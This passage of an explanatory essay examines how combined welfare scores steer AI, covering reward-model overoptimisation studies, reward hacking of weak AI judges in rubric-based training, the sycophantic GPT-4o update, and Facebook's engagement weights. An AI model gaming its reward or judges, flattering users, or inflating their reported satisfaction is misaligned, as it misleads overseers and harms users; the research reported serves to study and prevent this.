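Searching through more answers always helps when the scorer's errors are ordinary, though by less each time. But when errors are rare and huge, a machine that searches through 10,000 answers almost always picks one that was badly overrated and is no better than an answer drawn at random. If the overrated answers are also harmful, the machine picks a harmful one. The two right-hand columns simulate heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous values are common enough to dominate the extremes.

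The first row is worrying because, with only ten candidates, the two dangerous scorers look better than the safe one. A developer who tested all three this lightly would choose a dangerous one.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from the formal results that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. It also argues that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and calls for a firm limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI. The table supports the first claim. The second depends on how errors in real scores are distributed, which mathematics alone can't determine. Developers can look for the breaking point during training if they have a better measure of quality to check the score against.

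### Two rewards for one chatbot

Researchers usually study this problem with a stand-in for human judgement, because asking people to grade every answer is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated one fixed reward model as the true standard, used it to label data for a second reward model, and then optimised against the second. Past a certain point, higher scores from the second model went with lower scores from the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this from memorising the training data. The AI system does get better at the proxy, but the proxy no longer matches what users want.

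Those experiments used a single reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, as the first study of the problem in a combined reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched what a person had written, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Developers normally add such rewards together with fixed weights.

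Moskovitz and colleagues first trained models on each reward alone, with five runs per reward, and tracked a separate evaluation score. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward kept rising. They call the turning point a proxy point. They then plotted the evaluation score against both rewards together and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at different reward values from the two separate proxy points. The rewards were correlated, so raising one also moved the other, and the safe level of each depended on both.

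Stopping training early works for a single reward, but summed rewards reach their turning points at different times, and the total doesn't show which have passed theirs. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore constrained each reward separately. Their evidence is modest, because their evaluation score averaged other automatic measures of wording and variety, with no human ratings, and no run reached the predicted best point.

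Aggregation rules other than a sum can help when several reward models are meant to measure the same thing. Coste et al. (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined several reward models conservatively, for example by taking the lowest score any of them gave. When the machine picked the highest-scoring of many answers, this practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70 per cent, even with a quarter of the training labels deliberately made wrong.

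Taking the minimum serves a different purpose here than in a river grade. If five models grade helpfulness and one gives a much lower score, the other four have probably made an error that the AI system is exploiting. If health is high and friendship is low, both measurements can be correct. The result is therefore good evidence for using several graders for each component of a welfare objective, but it provides little evidence about how to combine the components. Neth also notes that a whole set of proxies can still miss the same thing.

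### Ninety per cent of the marks

Developers increasingly train language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular question. Another AI model acts as the judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The usual formula, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives it, is:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

This is a composite index, a weighted arithmetic mean in which each component is 0 or 1. A welfare objective for a chatbot might well take this form, since the Flourishing AI Benchmark already grades advice by weighted yes-or-no questions.

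Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. In each run, either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, marked the model's answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which took no part in the training, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

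They measured exploitation as the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so by the end most of the model's newly gained marks were undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't climb. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge to about the same extent in the medical runs.

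The errors were ordinary. In about a third of them, a criterion required two things and the judge gave the mark when the answer had only one. In about a fifth, the judge gave the mark to an answer that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

A better judge removes much of this problem, but Mahmoud and colleagues found another that remains. They had the panel of three models compare answers to medical questions from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91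 lower for conciseness.

The weights may explain why. Criteria about what an answer should contain carried 90.2 per cent of the total weight, while criteria about what it should avoid, or whether its claims were true, carried 8.6 per cent. The model's success rate on the first group rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, which added about 13.4 points out of 100 to its score, while a drop from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent on the second group subtracted about 0.2 points. Failing every criterion in the second group would have subtracted about 4.4 points, still far less than the gain from the first.

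This imbalance is understandable, because rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should include but not all the ways an answer can mislead. Even safety becomes something to include. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can earn the marks for telling patients to consult a doctor by adding a stock disclaimer, with no real thought about safety. The disclaimer earns credit in the same way that a park existing only on paper counts as a protected area.

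Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the medical runs on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. This is good evidence that the weak judge caused the first problem. It is less reassuring about the second, because HealthBench also gives 76 per cent of its weight to what an answer contains, and so has the same gap as the old test and won't reveal it.

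One reason for caution is that every judge in the study was an AI model, including those that compared answers without a rubric, and these models may all favour answers that patients wouldn't. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once. They didn't retrain with rubrics that had more penalties, so they showed only a correlation between the weights and the decline in quality.

Other researchers have begun to test causes and repairs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in the judge so that they can see when a model in training starts to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to learn the quirks of one fixed list. But this can't add a criterion that the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* (2026)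 raises a similar objection to repairs during training and proposes correcting the rubric beforehand. All of this work tries to improve the judge or the list. Changing how the scores are combined is a separate approach. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sum throughout, so their experiment can't show whether a geometric mean or a floor under accuracy would have protected their model.

### Eleven thousand over the target

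Adding scores together can lose a component, but a language model may also neglect one when each component is reported separately. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found this with four simple tasks in *BioBlue*. Without any training, they described each task to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in text, asked for a number at every step, and reported each reward and penalty on its own line with no total. Each model played every task ten times, for 100 steps each time.

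In one task, the models harvested a renewable resource whose stock could grow to 20 units. The stock regrew faster when the model left more of it. A full stock could sustain a harvest of 5 units per step indefinitely. GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock fill up and then take too little. In one run it repeated a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units to the end, an average of 3 per step. Claude 3.5 Haiku took so much that it slowed the regrowth, though it never emptied the stock.

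Both models did well at keeping a single randomly drifting quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. They had far more trouble with two such quantities, even though the two didn't affect each other. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 units over its target of 100. In another, it increased the amount it added by 5 units nearly every time and finished almost 11,000 units over the target.

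In the remaining task, the model had to build up two totals by dividing 10 units between them at each step, with a growing penalty for imbalance. From step 11 of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total and finished with 1,076 and 154. An even split would have given 615 each and about a third more reward, before counting the penalty. A reminder to balance the two improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still abandoned one total in a run with the reminder. In their summary of the work in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say that models that switch to one objective in this way usually don't recover.

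Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers add rewards together in training, and that this teaches models to favour corner solutions. They would try concave rewards instead, which grow more slowly the more of something there is, like the square roots in the city's budget. Their own figures make this hard to accept as the full explanation. Near the end of the run that finished 11,000 over, the model gained 325 points for consumption in a single step and lost about 110,000 for overshooting, so a model that was adding up the rewards in front of it would have stopped long before.

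Another of their hypotheses fits that run better. The models could see all their earlier moves, and may have continued the pattern in those moves instead of responding to the consequences. A steady climb of 300, 305, 310 looks like an easy pattern to continue. If this is right, the failure has more to do with long, repetitive tasks than with the rule for combining scores, and a better rule wouldn't fix it.

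*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises the same concern about decisions that affect nature. It notes that language models generally choose to protect life in obvious dilemmas, but warns that they may sacrifice living systems when given a quota or told to treat one metric as the only objective.

It is unclear whether newer models would still fail the balancing tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose revised their paper in February 2026, but it still covers only the original two models, both small and from 2024. They also chose to publish excerpts from the failed runs instead of failure rates, so the paper shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

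## Has a combined well-being score already steered deployed AI?

Companies have already used combined scores to steer widely used products. In January 2018 Facebook began ranking News Feed posts by a score it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and said publicly that this would be good for users' well-being. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, trained on a mixture of reward signals, including a new one based on whether users liked the answers.

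Facebook's score comes closer to a welfare objective, because the company justified it with research on well-being and set some of the weights by asking people what they found meaningful. But it counted clicks and comments and did not measure how people felt. OpenAI's new signal measured approval, which is at most one component of well-being.

Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to Congress and that journalists later obtained. The documents are good evidence of what employees measured and worried about, but weaker evidence of cause and effect.

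### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook justified the change by distinguishing active from passive use. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), both Facebook employees, reviewed the research for the company in *Hard Questions*. In one experiment, students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends. A study with Carnegie Mellon University linked exchanging more messages and comments to less depression and loneliness, especially when people heard from close friends, but broadcasting updates to everyone wasn't enough. In another study, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

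Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, appealed to research of this kind when he announced the change. In his post, which Preimesberger (2018) reprints in *Facebook Now Prioritizing Friends’ Posts Over News Items*, he predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. The company also had a commercial motive. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found in the documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

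Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and arrived at these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
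| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare, usually one with at least five different words | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies.) Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose interactions between friends count in full. A photo of a new baby that gets 60 likes and two long comments from friends scores 60 + (2 × 30) = 120 points. A post that provokes 20 strangers into writing long insults scores 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180. Because the score is a weighted sum, enough hostile comments can make up for having no interactions between friends, and the discount for strangers only raises the number required.

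The weights also departed from the research behind them. Ginsberg and Burke described benefits that came mainly from one-to-one contact with people the user cares about, but MSI gave points for comments from anyone. Many survey respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare earned at least five times as many points as a like. In setting the weights, staff also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. To that extent, the weights measured how well an interaction kept people posting, whether or not it benefited them.

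### Publishers and parties adapt

The early results were mixed. Fortune (2018) reported at the end of January that changes to the feed had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 5 per cent, much as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests that August indicated that the fall in comments had slowed and the change had mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had become worse.

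In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed post mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled to attract readers. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a business reason to complain. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a provocative story may attract both, but it still meant that publishers could profit from provoking people.

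Political parties noticed too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but used what worked. The parties may have preferred to blame an algorithm for their own conduct, but what they admitted was unflattering, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Not every party objected. In Stars and Stripes (2021), the social media chief of Poland's far-right Confederation party called Facebook's algorithm a "hate algorithm" and thought his party was good with emotional messages.

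Chilean landowners who cleared native forest to collect planting subsidies had responded to a measure in much the same way. But publishers and parties could see within hours which posts did well and try again the next day.

It is much harder to show that MSI made politics angrier overall. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period began before the new ranking, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of American local party pages that found engagement with Republican pages rose sharply on Facebook in 2018 but not on Twitter. The comparison makes a general change in political mood a less likely explanation, but Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, acknowledged that nobody could confirm the cause without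 access to the algorithm.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said that some divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Research on the 2020 election gives him some support. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* cites an experiment in which Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. But people who see more of the other side may also see more anger, and Facebook had already changed some of the ranking weights by then.

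### Five points for anger, then none

Facebook took about three years to correct one weight in the score. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that in 2017 Facebook made every emoji reaction worth five likes, including the angry face, on the theory that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response. An employee warned that this might favour controversial posts and spam. Facebook reduced the weight to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to lower the weight worldwide. It cut all the reactions to 1.5 in 2020, and that September it reduced the angry one to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

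Angry reactions made up only a small part of the total score. Users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at four points each, and before any discount for distance, angry reactions would have added 1.7 billion points a week, less than 3 per cent of what likes added. Someone checking which components mattered most to the overall score could easily have ignored them, even though their effect was concentrated on the posts that did the most harm.

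After the final cut, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site stayed the same. This is the best evidence that the weights themselves did damage, because it follows a change in the formula. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the angry face, because Facebook made other changes in the same round. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had been posting to push items up the feed.

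Penalties had a different problem. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's ranking score. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving normally pushed a post well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, which was still enough for first place when halved. Costanza's formula for ecosystem health has the same weakness, because vigour has no upper limit. A rule that kept harmful posts out of the top of the feed, whatever their score, would have worked.

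By 2020 Facebook was also protecting MSI, a score Zuckerberg had introduced for the sake of well-being. Part of the ranking favoured posts likely to be passed along chains of reshares. Reducing this preference for political and health posts had cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to her memo.

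Facebook's managers seem to have judged MSI largely by how much people used the site. When the metric reduced the number of daily Android users in India, the company mixed more video into the feed. By September 2018 it was using a similar mix in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase visits.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI had not been a "sea change", because the company already took likes, comments and shares into account. She said it had run three tests before launch and kept refining the formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to track them down. That team found many of the problems, but it couldn't change the weights without approval from above.

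### What people engage with and what they want

Facebook's documents cannot separate the effect of the ranking from people's own choices about whom to follow. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Twitter designed to separate the two. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

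The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Participants did not prefer these political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted from political posts.

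Readers reported more happiness from the ranked tweets, but also more anger, anxiety and sadness. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, because companies test their algorithms for whether people come back. If Twitter had measured well-being by happiness alone, it would have counted the ranked feed as an improvement.

The researchers also built a hypothetical feed from the tweets each person had said they wanted most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with the reader's views. What people say they want is therefore a better proxy in some respects but could be a worse one in another. Nobody used this feed, so the study doesn't show how it would have affected people over time.

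A later field experiment did follow people for two months (Northwestern University, 2026). Researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one they had designed to demote very frequent posters and toxic posts and promote constructive discussion. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants weekly. The redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. Together with Facebook's experience after it stopped rewarding anger, this suggests that companies may sometimes overestimate how much they would lose by using a less harmful score.

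### Changes that looked fine one at a time

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The model became sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published an explanation a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. These signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

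It did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank answer scores 80 on the primary signal and 50 on signals that favour agreeable answers, while a flattering answer scores 70 and 90. The table shows each answer's combined reward as the weight on the second group of signals increases.

| Weight on signals that favour agreement | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
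|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 15% (either of two changes alone) | 75.5 | 73 |
| 30% (both changes together) | 71 | 76 |

Two teams could each add 15 per cent and correctly report that the frank answer still scores higher, but combining their changes would make training reward flattery. Laboratory studies of combined rewards found related effects, but in this case the result reached the public.

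OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, and none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to win approval would probably do well in such a trial, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was better for people.

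The warning came from staff who spent time talking to the model. Some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive figures over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Facebook, by contrast, had taken more than a year to remove the points for anger after its own researchers connected them with misinformation. OpenAI had an earlier version ready, and no publishers or other users had built a business around the faulty one.

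OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes give the people judging a model something like a veto over the combined figures.

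The faulty behaviour, the added signal and the order of events are well documented, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have tested the cause directly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

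### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested that difference between short-term and long-term effects in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, an experiment that randomly assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots. After three weeks, as Ruan and colleagues summarise the results, people with the more sycophantic chatbots were less satisfied with their in-person contact and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that took return visits as a sign of approval would have preferred the more sycophantic chatbot, but under Ruan and colleagues' flourishing score, the drop in satisfaction would count as a loss in relational well-being.

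The explanation may be that participants compared how well the chatbot understood them with how well the people in their lives did. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by the people in their lives, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The difference between the groups was fairly small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. This narrowing statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the fall by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbots but not the feeling of being understood, so the experiment is stronger evidence that flattery had an effect than of how it worked.

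In another of their studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Repeated conversations might still do so.

The fall in satisfaction appeared in an exploratory, though preregistered, measure that relied on people's reports about their own lives. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without a chatbot but mainly compared flattering and neutral AI, so the result is better evidence about how to design a chatbot than about whether people would be better off without one.

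## How far does the comparison between ecosystems and human welfare hold?

The comparison between ecological indicators and welfare objectives for AI requires only that the scores are alike and that people use them in similar ways, so it can hold even if a society doesn't resemble an ecosystem. There are several reasons to doubt that designers of welfare objectives can learn much from cod quotas and habitat units. One is that the experiment with flattering chatbots depended on subjects who could describe how their lives were going, and ecologists have no such subjects.

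### What the scores share

Ecosystem scores and welfare scores both combine many goods into one number. Both leave out things that are hard to measure, such as the insects in a hedge or the quality of a friendship, and most let a high value on one component offset a low value on another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof about incomplete proxies covers attributes of any kind, so it applies in either field wherever its assumptions hold.

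Both fields also deal with losses that later gains can't undo, and a score recalculated each year can hide them. Suppose the relational well-being of 1,000 people falls from 60 to 40, stays there for ten years and then returns to 60. The last score equals the first, even though these people were lonelier for ten years. Similarly, a species count stays the same when a species new to the area replaces one that has died out.

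AI could make these problems worse by putting more optimisation pressure on a welfare score, but only during training. A company that checks the score once a year, before renewing a software contract, puts far less pressure on it than Chile's planting subsidies put on forest area over 38 years.

### Honest errors and chosen cases

Many of the ecological failures had nothing to do with optimisation. Nobody earned money by making the Living Planet Index fall or by keeping species richness steady. The lone viper and the zeros were problems of sampling and arithmetic, so they cannot show what happens when someone pursues a score. The forest subsidies, the protected-area targets and, to some extent, England's habitat units are better evidence. The cod case is intermediate, because captains kept their catch rates up for their own reasons.

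This objection limits the comparison but does not refute it. AI evaluations can also mislead people without anyone intending it, as when scores on the flourishing benchmark jumped after its designers changed the test. And a quirk of arithmetic that only misleads a reader can become an incentive for a machine that maximises the score. In the imaginary state B, which scored 95 for health, 85 for income and 10 for clean water, ten more points for water would raise the geometric mean by 11 points, while ten more for income would raise it by less than 2. A machine maximising that mean would therefore concentrate on the water figure, even if the easiest way to raise it was to corrupt the measurements.

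The cases are also a biased sample, since critics have little to write about when a measure works. A review of well-known failures might look much the same whether 5 or 50 in 100 indicators failed badly, so we can use it to learn how a score goes wrong but not to estimate how often that happens.

Ohio's fish index is one success to set against them, and health economics may offer another. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, counts years of life and gives less weight to years in poor health. British health officials use it to decide which treatments are worth paying for. Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *A Happy Choice*, cite it as proof that a measure can be useful without being perfect, because officials and researchers improved it as they used it. They are not neutral, since they want to extend the idea to the whole of life, and they don't compare Britain with a country that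 managed without QALYs. Still, officials have used the QALY to allocate large budgets for decades without an obvious disaster like the cod collapse.

### People can answer for themselves

British statisticians regularly ask people to answer, on a scale from 0 to 10, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" Layard and De Neve (2023), in *The Case for Wellbeing*, consider this more democratic than an expert's index because each person decides what matters. The answers agree quite well with ratings by friends, and they help to predict who will leave a job, get divorced or die early. Because pollsters can ask people directly, they don't need an equivalent of the more than 350 reference sites that Ohio's biologists needed to interpret their fish scores.

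People can also say what they would trade, which gives researchers a way to set weights that ecologists lack. JRC describes a method called equivalent income, which compares people's welfare using their own preferences. Suppose a person has an income of 50,000 euros and a health score of 70 out of 100. The researcher asks what income, combined with perfect health, would be just as good. Someone who would give up 1,000 euros for each point of health answers 20,000, and so is worse off than a healthy person with 40,000. Someone who would give up only 200 euros a point answers 44,000, and is better off than that healthy person.

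None of these answers is exact. When researchers asked the same people the life-satisfaction question twice, two weeks apart, their two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.55. Two people with the same circumstances and values may also use the scale differently. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, cites research in which people looking back consistently judged that their lives had improved, although the scores they gave at the time had stayed level, apparently because they had come to expect a better life for the same score.

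People, unlike ecosystems, can answer surveys and object to a score, but this difference is smaller than it seems. Newfoundland's inshore fishermen in effect objected on the cod's behalf, and the scientists were slow to listen. Facebook's users complained in the company's own surveys that their feeds had got worse, yet the company kept its formula. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew its flattering model within days. In each case, the outcome depended on whether someone with the power to change course took the complaint seriously.

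A more serious difficulty is that an AI system can influence the answers used to judge it. Frijters and colleagues warn that people can lie about their life satisfaction and that their answers are easy to manipulate through survey design. Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026), in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, add that earlier questions can affect the answers to later ones, and that people who have adapted to hardship may report being satisfied. They know of no evidence that people answer strategically to sway politics. But an AI system could raise reported satisfaction without anyone lying, by putting people in a good mood just before the question or by gradually lowering their expectations.

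Even a small influence on people's answers could look like a large benefit. According to Frijters and colleagues, finding a partner raises life satisfaction in Britain by about 0.28 points. A chatbot that raised people's answers by 0.3 points through flattery alone would appear to have helped them slightly more than finding a partner does.

The three-week experiment suggests that self-reports can still expose the problem if researchers ask about the right things. Asking people about their in-person contact revealed a downside that asking about the chatbot would probably have missed. Their answers would become a less reliable check if developers also rewarded the chatbot for them.

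### The dispute over master numbers

Governments already have a working version of a single welfare score, the well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. In the example in the Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY*, a programme produces one by raising someone's life satisfaction from 5 to 6 for a year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how British officials can use such evidence to compare policies, and a background paper to that guidance recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY.

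The philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2022), in *Why public policy shouldn’t be guided by master numbers*, objects to the search for one figure that captures everything people value. She imagines a town deciding whether to fund a library that would make residents better informed but harm their mental health. An expert could spare the town the argument by estimating the library's effect in WELLBYs, but that estimate would be based only on how satisfied residents said they were with their lives. It would leave out how much they think, as citizens, an informed public matters. Alexandrova would keep several indicators and let people argue openly about which matters most when they conflict.

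Her example is imaginary, but Frijters and colleagues report a similar real result. In Britain, an extra year of compulsory schooling lowered people's later life satisfaction by about 0.03 points. At £13,000 a point, that costs £390 per person per year. Few people would conclude that children should leave school earlier, because most people value education for reasons besides life satisfaction.

A single number can also hide a disagreement about fairness. In *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) compares two policies. One gives each of ten million people a 0.002 per cent risk of losing 30 WELLBYs. The other gives each of 1,000 people a 10 per cent risk of the same loss. The expected losses are 6,000 WELLBYs under the first policy and 3,000 under the second, so an official who only adds them up will choose the second. Yet many people would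 find it unfair to concentrate the risk on so few. Thoma worries that a recommendation based on one metric hides such moral choices and gives them the authority of science.

Defenders of the single number reply that officials make these trade-offs anyway. The economist Richard Layard argues that anyone who chooses between policies must have some view of which goals matter most, and that it would be better to make this view explicit. Fleurbaey argues that consistent decisions made from a dashboard reveal a ranking, which a formula could represent. Suppose a minister accepts a loss of 20 points in relational well-being for a gain of 25 in financial well-being, but refuses to lose 30 for the same gain. If the rate of exchange is constant, the minister implicitly values a relational point at between 0.83 and 1.25 financial points.

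Leaving something out of the calculation in effect gives it a weight of zero. For this reason, *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for assessing public spending, puts a value on small changes in the risk of death. A common unit can also draw attention to neglected problems. Layard estimates that lifting one person out of misery costs about £10,000 a year by treating depression and anxiety, compared with £180,000 by raising people above the poverty line. He calls the analysis very crude, but even a rough eighteenfold difference is worth knowing about.

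The defenders' argument is strong against anyone who thinks a dashboard avoids trade-offs, but Thoma and Alexandrova both accept that someone has to make them, and they want elected politicians to do it in public. Life satisfaction is also a strange remedy for hidden weights, because a person who answers 7 has weighed health against money and friendship privately, and researchers can only estimate the average weights afterwards with statistical models.

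WELLBYs also depend on technical choices. To value extra years of life, an analyst has to decide which life-satisfaction score is no better than being dead. Using 0 is simplest, but Frijters and colleagues cite a British study that estimated the point at around 2. If a treatment gives ten more years to someone whose satisfaction is 3, it produces 30 WELLBYs with the point at 0 and 10 with it at 2. For someone at 8, the figures are 80 and 60. Moving the point from 0 to 2 therefore raises the value of the happier person's extra years from less than three times the unhappier person's to six times.

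The British government uses a compromise. Its Green Book tells officials to rank options by a summary measure of costs and benefits, but also says that no single measure is enough to judge value for money. Officials must separately consider risks, effects on different groups and benefits that nobody can price. Burger and colleagues propose something similar, with life satisfaction as the headline figure on a dashboard. They warn that a dashboard without a headline figure lets politicians pick whichever figures suit them.

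Fleurbaey would go further and publish several headline numbers, one for each major view of justice. A utilitarian index would add up everyone's well-being, while an egalitarian one would focus on the worst off. A libertarian one might compare people's income after tax with what they earned, so a rich person who paid a larger share in tax would count as worse off than a poor one. Similarly, AI models ranked differently on Gloo's two benchmarks, one of which used general criteria and the other Christian criteria.

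AI training makes both sides of the dispute more pressing. Nobody debates each trade-off during a training run, so the debate that Alexandrova finds missing has to happen before training or not at all. Training also has to reward some answers over others, so a developer who declines to choose weights will get whatever weights the data and reward signals imply.

### What a language model already knows

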